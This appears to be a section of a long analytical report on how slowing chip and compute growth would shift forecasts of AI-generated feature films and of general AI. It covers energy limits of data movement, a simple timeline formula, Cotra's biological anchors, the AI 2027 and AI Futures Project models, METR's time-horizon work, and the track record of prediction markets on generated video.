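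The energy needed to move data is harder to reduce. Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules for reading a single bit from ordinary memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as one operation on it. Sending the number across the chip takes about 10 picojoules. The chip sends a bit by charging a wire, which takes energy that depends on the wire's length, its capacitance per centimetre (how much charge it stores) and the square of the voltage.

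Smaller transistors barely change the capacitance of each centimetre of wire, which has hardly fallen in one or two decades. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation could reduce the capacitance by a factor of about four at most, and many suitable materials are too brittle for chip factories. Any larger energy saving has to come from lower voltages, shorter wires or moving less data.

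New packaging can put memory and logic closer together and combine several dies so they work like one large chip. I-Connect007 reports that TSMC is also combining electronic and optical circuits in a single module for the networking chips that connect AI processors. These methods could keep whole systems improving after transistors stop shrinking, though they don't reduce the energy each arithmetic operation uses.

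Specialised chips offer another gain. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can do in one clock cycle, while a simple multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve those operations, that is about ten times as many as the multiplication requires. A chip that did fewer kinds of work could leave some of them out. Google's TPUs already follow this approach. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of them through the chip company Broadcom doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

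Video generation may suit such chips well, because a diffusion transformer repeats the same few operations on a very large number of tokens. But methods may change faster than chips. A chip designed for full attention and 50 denoising steps would already be a poor match for models that skip most comparisons between tokens and need only four steps.

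## How do hardware assumptions turn into early or late dates?

The same slowdown in chip progress can delay AI-generated films by a few weeks or by almost thirty years, depending on how fast everything else improves. A short formula shows why, and the best-known forecasts of general AI use more elaborate versions of it.

### The date formula

A forecaster starts with a requirement, such as a film for $100, and works out how far today's systems fall short of it. Call the improvement they need $R$. The forecaster then estimates the combined yearly gain, $g$, by multiplying the yearly growth in computation per dollar, in spending and in algorithmic efficiency. After $t$ years, the total gain is $g^t$. Setting this equal to $R$ and solving for $t$ gives

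$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

Cutting the reported $400,000 compute bill for *Hell Grind* to $100 requires a 4,000-fold improvement. The budget is fixed, so growth in spending doesn't shorten the wait. If hardware improves by the older estimate of 1.3x a year and methods don't improve, the formula gives a wait of $8.29/0.262$, or about 32 years. If better methods also cut the computation to a third each year, the combined gain is 3.9x a year and the wait is about six years.

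A slowdown needs one more step. If the yearly gain falls from $g$ to $g'$ after $s$ years, the total wait becomes

$$t = s + \frac{\ln R - s\ln g}{\ln g'}$$

The table starts in mid-2026 and assumes that in every row hardware contributes 1.3x a year and better methods supply the rest. In the slowdown columns, each doubling takes twice as long from the start of 2029, so the hardware gain falls to 1.14x a year.

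| Combined gain a year | Years needed | Date | Delay if only chips slow | Delay if chips and methods slow | Delay if the film needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (hardware alone) | 32 | 2058 | 29 years | 29 years | 9 years |
| 3x | 7.5 | early 2034 | 8 months | 5 years | 2 years |
| 4x | 6 | mid-2032 | 4 months | 3.5 years | 1 year 8 months |
| 10x | 3.6 | early 2030 | under a month | 13 months | 1 year |

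Even if chips stopped improving in 2029, the 4x forecast would slip by only ten months. It would slip by years only if progress in methods also slowed.

Delays can also combine to more than their sum. Against a baseline of 4x growth a year, a general slowdown alone adds 3.5 years, and a film that needs ten times as much computing alone adds 1 year 8 months. Together they add almost seven years, because all of the extra computing falls in the slow period.

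Errors in the growth rate shift the predicted date more than errors in the requirement. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found the same pattern in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which projects how long a task AI agents will be able to complete. AI that can do month-long tasks would arrive 4.8 years later if task length took twice as long to double, but only 0.6 years later if the starting task length were halved.

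Overestimating the growth rate shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same factor. For a forecaster who expects 4x growth a year, the $100 film arrives two years early if the true rate is 8x and six years late if it is 2x. A forecast that gives only a single year leaves out the chance of a much later date.

### How plausible are the fast rates for film?

The formula assumes the gains continue for as long as they are needed. In the 4x row, better chips make the film only about five times cheaper by 2032, so better methods have to provide the remaining factor of about 830. TurboDiffusion cut the computation for a clip by a factor of 75 to 100 compared with a model that runs once per step. Reducing the takes for each shot from 64 to 4 would save another factor of 16. Together these would save a factor of at least 1,200, which would be enough.

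But ByteDance may already use some of these methods in Seedance, the model probably behind *Hell Grind*. If so, a forecaster who applied the full factor would count part of the saving twice.

The starting bill probably also includes sellers' profits. Renting chips to generate the same footage with the fastest open methods might cost only $2,000 to $5,000. Cutting that to $100 would take a 20- to 50-fold improvement, which hardware alone would deliver in 11 to 15 years. At 4x a year it would take less than three years, but that rate would require new methods beyond those already included in the lower bill.

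### The formula can't date a better film

All of these dates are for making the same film, with the same faults, at a lower price. Reviewers of *Hell Grind* complained about characters who laugh in unison, and a $100 version would have the same fault. Making a good film may require a different model, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to train one.

Evidence on falling costs may not help much with this question. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, warns that better methods may make existing abilities cheaper faster than they produce new ones. In that case, a film like *Hell Grind* could become much cheaper to make long before anyone used AI to make a film as good as a big studio's.

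Hernandez and Brown argue nearly the opposite in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They imagine enlarging a 2013 program that learned to play video games until it matched AlphaGo, the program that later mastered the board game Go. The enlarged program could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo, or more. On this view, researchers make much of their progress before a new ability first appears, when nobody can measure that progress as a saving in computation. Progress toward the first good film could then be much faster than the decline in the computation needed to generate clips.

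The two arguments support adjusting a date in opposite directions, and there is too little evidence from video to choose between them.

### Biological anchors: a forecast that got the chips right

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this kind of calculation to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report is known as "biological anchors" because she based the computing requirement on biology. One anchor was the computing capacity of the human brain. The largest was the computation done by all animal brains over the history of evolution, which she estimated at about $10^{45}$ FLOP. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train.

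Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. She then projected computation per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when a developer could afford the training run. Her median date was about 2050.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) looks at why that date now seems too late. Cotra's forecasts of spending and computation per dollar were close, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and according to data from Epoch AI, it improved by 200% a year, tripling annually.

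She and Tom Davidson, who published an updated model in 2023, expected effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. That gap includes the smaller errors. If both rates were constant, growth that takes 30 years at 3.6x would take about 16 years at 10.7x. Correcting algorithmic efficiency alone would save 12 of those 14 years.

Davidson's model gives earlier dates because it also includes AI speeding up AI research. Its median was 2043 with his own numbers. John Crox, who checked the model in 2025, got a median of 2030 using Epoch AI's numbers.

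Cotra based her efficiency rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She expected slower progress on transformative AI, partly because researchers can't work directly on a target that nobody has reached. She therefore assumed that the computation needed would halve only every two and a half years, as a reader points out in a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

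Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra should have adjusted in the other direction, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room left to reduce the computation, while methods for the most advanced AI could still improve a lot. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

Forecasters of AI films could make the same mistake. They can look up detailed chip prices, but they have only a few papers on the efficiency of video methods, and most of those compare two models on short clips. The hardware forecast will look more careful, even though the date may depend mostly on efficiency.

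Cotra also set the starting value for computation per dollar almost ten times too low. At the growth she expected, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by less than two years, so it affected the forecast much less than the wrong growth rate did.

Cotra later revised her dates mostly because she changed her estimate of how much computing transformative AI would require. In 2022, she gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, according to a summary of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). Her median moved ten years earlier, to about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, and she thought training on short tasks might be enough to reach it. Progress had also been surprisingly fast.

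In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, writes that the software forecasts she made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative", ten months before they were due.

### How AI 2027 uses its compute forecast

The scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that take over AI research within a few years. In its compute forecast, Dean expects the world's computing power to grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's to grow 3.4x, because the company also gains a larger share of the world's chips. By December 2027, the company would have about 40 times as much computing power as three years earlier.

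In the scenario, the automated research runs on this compute. Dean assigns 35% of it to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and only 5 to 10% to running the AI researchers. A shortage of chips would therefore mostly mean fewer experiments, even if there were enough to run a very large number of AI researchers.

By this formula, if the leading company's compute grew only as fast as the world's, it would take until mid-2029 to grow 40-fold. At 1.7x a year, the rate that follows from Dean's expectation of slower chip production after 2027, 40-fold growth would take about seven years from the end of 2024 instead of three.

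Newer forecasts predict slower growth. The scenario *Europe 2031* builds on Dean's compute forecast, but puts the electrical capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 370 gigawatts in 2031, whereas Dean's forecast was 435 gigawatts in 2030. Growth in capacity has already fallen from a historical 3.4x a year to around 2.2x, and the scenario predicts that it will fall to 1.25x by 2031. A tenfold expansion takes about three years at 2.2x and about ten at 1.25x. These figures measure electricity, so computing power would grow faster than this if chips became more efficient.

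The larger changes to the dates had little to do with hardware. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than in its earlier model. The main reason it gave was that it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

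These models estimate the requirement from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A forecaster has to decide how long the horizon must be before an AI can replace programmers, and how much effective compute is needed to reach that length. If each doubling of the horizon needs less compute than the previous one, the requirement is much lower than if every doubling needs the same amount.

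METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this one assumption could move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year shift is larger than any hardware assumption discussed here produces in a date for general AI. The paper's simpler model has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33, and it predicts that AI could do 99% of AI research by about 2032.

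### What would a compute slowdown do?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what happens to the time horizon if compute grows more slowly. In their model, compute counts twice. A developer uses some of it to train larger models and some of it for the experiments through which researchers find better methods. They assume that progress in methods depends on experiments alone and that new ideas get harder to find. After a short adjustment, this gives

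$$\text{growth of the horizon} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\times\text{growth of compute}$$

$\gamma$ measures how much the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%, which they estimate at about 0.45%. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ measures how much methods improve when experimental compute rises by 1%, for which they cite an estimate of 0.95%. With these values, almost half of the progress comes from better methods, but that half also depends on growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

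They tested part of this on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope for all the models and tests explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, but the share explained rose to 95% when they accounted for the larger Llama models having been trained on too little data for their size.

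The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which spending grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under these projections, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. As in the film example, harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

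The model may underestimate the delay from a slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, each further gain takes more compute, and AI would reach one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

The model may also be too pessimistic because it leaves out the work of researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add OpenAI's growing staff, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that find better methods without needing many more experiments would make a much larger difference. Many optimists expect such systems, but the model excludes them by assumption.

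The old trend is also a questionable baseline because it is based on steady growth since 2019. Astral Codex Ten points to an acceleration around 2024, when developers began to let models use more computation while answering. If that faster pace continued, both 2029 and 2033 would be too late. OpenAI's spending has also grown faster so far in 2026 than it did before, so the projected slowdown hasn't started.

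For the film example, this model supports the column in which chips and methods slow together. Anyone who expects better methods to make up for a slowdown in chips has to explain how researchers will keep finding those methods with fewer chips for experiments.

### What do optimists and pessimists disagree about?

The table shows how far a single change moves some of these dates. The row for Dean uses his growth rates in the formula above, and the other dates come from the sources.

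| Source | Assumption that changes | Milestone | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | the leading company's share of chips grows, or stays constant | 40 times the compute of late 2024 | end of 2027 | mid-2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | compute keeps its trend, or slows after 2028 | one-month tasks, half the time | 2029 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI | waits for new capacity stay the same, or lengthen | $1 trillion of compute for OpenAI | 2030 | 2035 |
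| Astral Codex Ten, on Davidson | effective compute grows 10.7x a year, or 3.6x | artificial general intelligence | 2030 | 2043 |
| METR, on the AI Futures Project | each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, or doesn't | automated coder | 2028 | 2049 |

Forecasters disagree least about the chips themselves. Dean expects them to improve 1.35x a year, and Epoch AI's newer measure of price-performance gives 1.49x. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 1.6, which is small compared with the 3x that better methods might gain in a single year.

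Spending causes more disagreement. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in stages and wait longer before each one, while optimists expect revenue to pay for larger and larger purchases. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute.

Ord's date fits an argument that Epoch AI made in 2025. A developer can grow the compute in its largest training runs faster than its total compute by taking chips away from other work, but only until training uses most of its chips. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, until 2026 or 2027.

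Slower growth in spending would delay any film that needs a much larger training run. It would delay the $100 film only if chips or methods improved more slowly as a result.

Predicted dates differ most because of assumptions about efficiency and about what a good film requires. People who expect films soon usually assume that methods will keep improving quickly and that a good film needs little more than a coherent version of today's clips. Those who say hardware isn't the main obstacle reject the second assumption, so a better chip forecast wouldn't change their minds.

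A slow forecast is also less certain than a fast one. AI Futures Project noted in a reply to a reader that compute and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly further into the future. If AI misses the early dates, each remaining step takes longer, which spreads the possible dates over more years.

### Better methods may need growing compute

The formula multiplies the gains from chips, spending and methods as if each would continue without the others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) present evidence that they wouldn't. They tried to identify the sources of language models' efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues had estimated at a factor of 22,000.

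Researchers removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested cut compute by less than a factor of 10. Improvements they knew only from other papers might add slightly less than another factor of 10, which leaves most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained.

The team then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the design they replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By extending this trend to the scale of training in 2023, the team estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7.

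In total, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the two changes that save more as budgets grow. A developer with a small, fixed budget might have gained only 20-fold in a decade from better methods, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The real gap could be smaller, because nobody had carefully tuned LSTMs for large compute budgets. The study also leaves out reasoning models and most of the gains from better data.

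In the usual model, AI capability is $A \cdot T$, the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute, so better algorithms always help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while $A$ is smaller than $T$. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would level off at $T^2$, however good the algorithms became.

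The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best with large budgets because budgets were growing and such methods gave better results. With fixed budgets, they might look for different methods. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing progress at several fixed levels of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from many models' test scores, leaves that comparison for future work.

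A compute slowdown probably matters less for making films cheaper than for making them better. TurboDiffusion reduced the computation a finished model needs and ran on a single home graphics card, so that kind of saving doesn't require ever larger training runs. A model that can follow a story for 100 minutes might need a larger run, in which case a slowdown could delay both the run and the methods that would have reduced the computation it needs.

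### Nobody knows the threshold in advance

Cotra could compare her computing requirement with a human brain, but her estimates still spanned many orders of magnitude. Films have no similar reference point. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the method only as a way to set limits on the date, and he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard.

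The slower effective compute grows, the more an error in the estimated requirement shifts the date. Suppose the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than a forecaster thinks. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, this adds about three years. At 3.6x it adds more than five, and at 1.3x it adds 26. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that, over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude, choosing a different plausible anchor in Cotra's forecast changed the date less than the error in algorithmic efficiency did.

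The Rubik's Cube experiment shows how wide the range could be for video. Even for a toy with exact rules, two estimates of the training compute needed for 98% accuracy on single turns differed by a factor of 18,000. Covering that range would take six years if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, and 24 years if they grew 1.5x a year, roughly what better chips would deliver with a flat budget.

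There may also be no threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI, criticised Cotra's method partly because he expected a new approach to AI that would make her calculations irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such approach had appeared by early 2026, and progress had continued to follow compute fairly smoothly. This supports forecasters who use compute to predict general AI, but for films, nobody has yet measured a comparable trend in how well a model tells a story.

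## How well have forecasts of generated video done so far?

Nobody has measured how fast models are getting better at telling stories, so people who forecast AI films rely largely on judgement. Most of their predicted dates that have passed were too early, but rarely because they expected too much from chips.

### The price of the 2028 question

Scott Alexander opened his market on AI films in early 2023. The prices around the announcement of OpenAI's first Sora model come from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), and the June 2026 price comes from Accrue's *Markets by Scott Alexander*. The other prices come from Manifold. The September 2024 date is approximate.

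| Date | Chance of a yes | Recent event |
|---|---|---|
| early February 2024 | about 30% | |
| 19 February 2024 | about 40% | OpenAI announces Sora |
| September 2024 | 40% | |
| early 2025 | 37 to 40% | |
| 24 May 2025 | 38% | Google releases Veo 3, which adds sound |
| 18 April 2026 | 26% | OpenAI announces that it will close Sora |
| 10 June 2026 | 32% | Higgsfield shows *Hell Grind* |

Only Sora's announcement clearly moved the price. After Veo 3, a trader on Manifold said the market "essentially didn't update" and took this as a sign of good calibration, but another replied that there was too little evidence to show that.

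Sora's closure may explain some of the fall to 26%, since at least one trader bet against the film because of it, but the price should fall anyway as the deadline approaches. If the film were equally likely to appear in any month, a 38% chance in May 2025 would shrink to 27% by April 2026 and 25% by June. The actual price in June was 32%, which suggests that traders had become more hopeful, perhaps because of the first AI features. Creative Bloq wrote that the idea of making one had seemed "fairly risible" a few months earlier. The calculation is crude, because the film becomes more likely in later months if the technology keeps improving. The price would then fall more slowly, and 26% in April would reflect some bad news.

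### What can a play-money price show?

The price combines the opinions of 4,463 traders, but those who bet more have more influence. It fell between late 2023 and early 2024, which Alexander couldn't explain. A reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that one trader had sold all their shares. Someone in the same discussion suggested that traders were mostly guessing what other traders would guess.

Long waits also keep prices from falling very low. At 32%, a bet on "no" costs 68 units of play money and pays 100 if the film doesn't appear, a gain of 47% in about a year and a half. At 5%, the gain would be about 5%, which is hardly worth the wait. One sceptic wrote that anything above 2 or 3% was ridiculous, but the market probably couldn't fall that far even if most traders agreed. The wait can't explain a price of 32%, though, because sceptics still have plenty to gain by betting against the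 film.

Traders also have to guess how strictly Alexander will judge "high-quality". Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality ...* helps separate this uncertainty from doubts about whether AI can make a film at all. It requires only a film as good as *The Room*, a famously bad one, with a minimally coherent plot. In September 2024 it stood at 68%, compared with 40% for the main question. These prices imply a 32% chance of no watchable film, a 28% chance of a watchable film that isn't good enough, and a 40% chance of a good one, so nearly half of the doubt was about quality. The comparison is rough because the low-quality market had only 205 traders.

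Even the final outcome will be weak evidence of whether 32% was a sensible forecast, since yes and no are both quite possible at those odds.

### What traders argue about

The forecasters who mention hardware are mostly optimists. In early 2025, a trader on Manifold wrote that developers already knew how to make video and "just lack the compute". He calculated that a system which takes a few minutes to make five seconds of video could make 24 minutes a day, so a studio could easily afford the computing time for a film. He was right about generation, since 90 minutes would take less than four days at that rate. But this also means that a shortage of chips for generation couldn't have been what was holding developers back.

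Another optimist expected progress to come from more training compute. He thought Sora was about as large as HunyuanVideo and that the compute used in training runs was doubling every five to six months, which would give a video model 1,000 times as much by 2028. The growth rate was about right for leading language models, but video developers didn't have to use their chips that way, and OpenAI chose not to. It's also unclear whether 1,000 times the compute would be enough. By the scaling law that Ge and colleagues measured, it would remove about 70% of the reducible error on five-second clips, but that error doesn't measure whether a plot is coherent.

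One sceptic replied that larger models are harder to train because the difficulty of finding the right behaviour grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This conflicts with the measured scaling laws, in which larger models reached lower errors. He was also too confident that nobody had a way to teach models that objects continue to exist when out of sight. With more training, models in the Rubik's Cube experiment became much better at keeping track of hidden stickers. He may still win his bet for other reasons.

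A trader made a more successful prediction, imagining a system that produces one usable clip in 50 and uses a second AI to discard the rest. The cost of generation would then be the limit. A year later, the makers of *Hell Grind* kept about one clip in 64, but people selected the clips, so using an AI for that step remains unproven.

By May 2025, another trader had written a program to turn a prompt into a script, then shots, then a film, and wanted $3,000 in Google credits to run it. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes a similar attempt that cost $5,146 in 2026, so his estimate was quite good. He doubted that the result would be worth the money, because voices and faces changed between clips and the program lacked a director's eye. He added on Manifold that films follow many unwritten conventions, such as showing viewers where to look, and that current models were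 "not even in the right ballpark".

At the end of 2023, most video products made clips of 3 to 4 seconds, according to *Why 2023 Was AI Video's Breakout Year* (Moore, 2024). By July 2026, the longest single generation was 30 seconds, which means a doubling every nine or ten months. At that pace, an hour would be possible in 2031 or 2032, though the first good film could come at a different time because films don't need hour-long shots. This record doesn't support some optimists' claim that progress in length speeds up. They argued that a model that can make an hour of video has little new to learn for the second hour, and one expected the step from a minute to an hour to take much less time than the step from a second to a minute.

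One of the largest bettors against the film explained his reasons on Astral Codex Ten just after Sora's debut. He thought Sora's pictures were very good, but that people's clothes and hair changed even in simple scenes and some figures walked into the ground and disappeared. He expected these flaws to become far worse with several characters. He also assumed Sora was very expensive to run, but said this "isn't a huge crux". In the same discussion, a reader described spending weeks trying to get GPT-4 to plot a detective story. GPT-4 left out the details needed for clues, and fixing one part of the plot broke another. It also couldn't outline the first Harry Potter book with half of its causes and effects intact.

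Before 2026, the sceptics worried mainly about consistency, plot and Alexander's standards, not about a shortage of chips. Cost came up more after OpenAI closed Sora. A trader on Manifold guessed that 99% of Sora's videos got three views each while costing far more than ordinary uploads. That argument is about whether video is worth the chips, and hardly applies to a single showpiece film.

The AI account that called the film "not a scaling problem" gave it a 12 to 15% chance. FutureSearch (2026) also considers it "very unlikely" by January 2028. It argues that clips last only 8 to 20 seconds, that *Hell Grind* and the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets* relied on human selection, and that companies can earn more by selling tools to filmmakers than by replacing them. None of these reasons involves computing power. FutureSearch does allow that a laboratory could connect a language model to short-clip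 generators and show a film privately, and it takes Google's partnership with the studio A24, worth about $75 million, as a sign of interest in longer work. ByteDance reached 30 seconds in July, so the figure for clip length is already out of date, but clip length matters little if a system can join short clips.

### Questions that have already resolved

The best-documented resolved question is Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?*. It required five-second clips of one animal in action, such as a snake slithering or a whale jumping. The clips had to be realistic enough that, in a compilation of 20 clips presented as real, fewer than 10% of attentive viewers would suspect the generated one. A company could pick its best examples, as long as it had more than one.

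The question's creator resolved it as no in January 2026, after resolving an earlier version as no at the end of 2024. Traders gave the earlier version, Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?*, a 66% chance in September 2024 and still gave it 48% two weeks before the deadline. Hardware probably doesn't explain the miss, since anyone could afford to generate hundreds of five-second clips and keep the best. Either the models couldn't yet make animals move convincingly or traders expected a more lenient judge. Some traders thought the 2026 answer should have been yes. The creator rejected several clips because the movement was too short or was mostly walking, and found other faults such as legs passing through solid objects.

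Accrue's *Markets by Vincent Luczkow* lists seven more resolved questions. Three were about whether AI would generate realistic video from a description by the start of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Another was about "reasonably good video ads" by the start of 2024, and the rest were about dialogue, full sound and short films. Their final prices were between 1% and 6%, which almost certainly means all seven resolved as no. These prices don't show how well traders forecast, because by the end traders could see the answers.

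The forecast for advertisements seems to have been about a year too early. IBM reports that Coca-Cola released its first AI-generated Christmas advertisement in 2024. The forum post *Veo-2 Can Produce Realistic Ads* made that claim after Google released the model in December 2024. An advertisement is an easier test than a film because it can be short and a company can pay people to select and edit the clips.

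Forecasters did much worse on *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* (2019), a question on Metaculus, which collects forecasts without betting. When the question closed to new forecasts at the end of 2021, the median forecast from 74 forecasters was January 2023, and half of the combined probability fell between June 2022 and December 2023. No public model could turn text into video at the start of 2023, according to Moore, and a year later most products could still make only a few seconds of video. The question was still unresolved in August 2025.

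The video needed to be only 256 by 256 pixels. With HunyuanVideo's design, two minutes at that size would take about $1.5\times10^{18}$ FLOP, a little over twice as much as five seconds at 720p. One H100 could generate it in about an hour. The forecasters were wrong because they expected the methods, and perhaps the large training runs, to come sooner than they did, not because generating such a video takes too much hardware.

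Metaculus forecasters have since become more cautious. In March 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) was July 2030. By November, it had moved nine months later, to April 2031, according to the related questions on Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article that it claims ...* (2024). Forecasters expect commercial success earlier, with a median of June 2029 in Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1 ...* (2022).

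### Predictions by directors, researchers and executives

Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame* and sits on the boards of several AI companies, said in April 2023 that a fully AI-generated film would arrive within two years. He also imagined viewers ordering a romantic comedy starring themselves and Marilyn Monroe. Landymore (2026), in *Three Years Ago Today, “Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be ...*, found no fully AI-generated film a year after the two-year deadline. *Hell Grind*, which appeared the following month, qualifies if only the picture and sound have to come from AI, and by that standard Russo's forecast was about 13 months too early. If AI also has to write and direct, the film still doesn't exist. Russo's argument, as Landymore reports it, included no assumption about hardware.

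Anastasis Germanidis, a co-founder of Runway, published predictions for 2024 in *New Tools to Tell New Stories*. He expected new interactive products as large models became faster to run. That was broadly right, though real-time worlds such as Genie 3 came in 2025. He also expected a "nontrivial percentage" of online video to use generative models in some way by the end of 2024, but that forecast is too vague to check.

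In MIT Technology Review's *What's next for generative video* (2024), Yishu Miao, who ran the video start-up Haiper, compared the video models of early 2024 to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. He didn't say when video would have its equivalent of ChatGPT, but his comparison implies a date. ChatGPT came out three years and nine months after GPT-2, and the same interval after Sora's announcement ends in November 2027, just before Alexander's deadline. Video may not follow the same timetable, particularly if companies keep devoting more of their chips to language models.

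Tianwei Yin's prediction has the clearest technical basis. In late 2025 he told Scientific American that systems would generate five-minute videos by the next year and could generate hour-long ones not long after, because causal generation needs much less computation at each step. He was right about the computation, and by 2026 researchers were testing videos of about four minutes. But commercial products still stop at 30 seconds per generation, and the research tests didn't check whether a story made sense. If hour-long videos arrive later than he predicted, drift is a likely cause. Hardware could also contribute to the delay, because causal models need a lot of memory.

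Elon Musk promised "Full movies by the end of this year" on 17 June 2026, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Could Grok's Latest AI Video Tool Soon Make Movies?* (2026). In a July post reproduced in Instapundit's *20 MINUTES INTO THE FUTURE* (2026), he said xAI's Grok Imagine would make a full-length, historically accurate *Odyssey* before the year ended. He didn't say how much of the work people would do. A team working like the makers of *Hell Grind* could probably meet the deadline, so meeting it wouldn't show that xAI's model can make a film alone.

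### Errors about cost and demand

At the end of 2024, *Generative Video Takes Off* said that clips were short because keeping them consistent took so much computation, and reported that Sora could take 10 to 20 minutes to make three seconds of video. Even at that speed, 100 minutes of footage would have taken only two to four weeks. A forecast that generation would stay this slow would have been badly wrong, because a year later TurboDiffusion needed only 24 seconds to make a five-second clip.

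Prices have fallen less than some people hoped. In February 2024, a reader of Astral Codex Ten cited a forecast that video would cost over 50 cents a minute by the end of the year, and concluded that films would soon be very cheap. In mid-2026, Google's Gemini Omni Flash cost 10 cents a second, according to *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*. That is $6 a minute, or twelve times 50 cents. Google later cut the price to 7 cents a second, which is still more than eight times 50 cents a minute. Sharper pictures, sound and sellers' profits probably explain more of the price than slow chips do, since an H100 running LongLive can generate rough, silent footage for about 4 cents a minute.

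Scientific American expected Disney+ to start streaming clips made by Sora's users in early 2026, when Disney's agreement with OpenAI was due to begin. Instead, OpenAI closed Sora. The mistake was about demand, so even a perfect forecast of chip performance wouldn't have prevented it.

These forecasts are a very small sample. Nine resolved questions on Manifold come from only two authors, and they overlap so much that they provide perhaps two or three independent tests. For example, if AI can't make realistic video by 2024, it can't make realistic video with dialogue by then either. Journalists are also more likely to revisit a famous director's failed prediction than a cautious one that came true. The supply of AI computing power has kept growing quickly, so none of these forecasts has been tested during a hardware slowdown.
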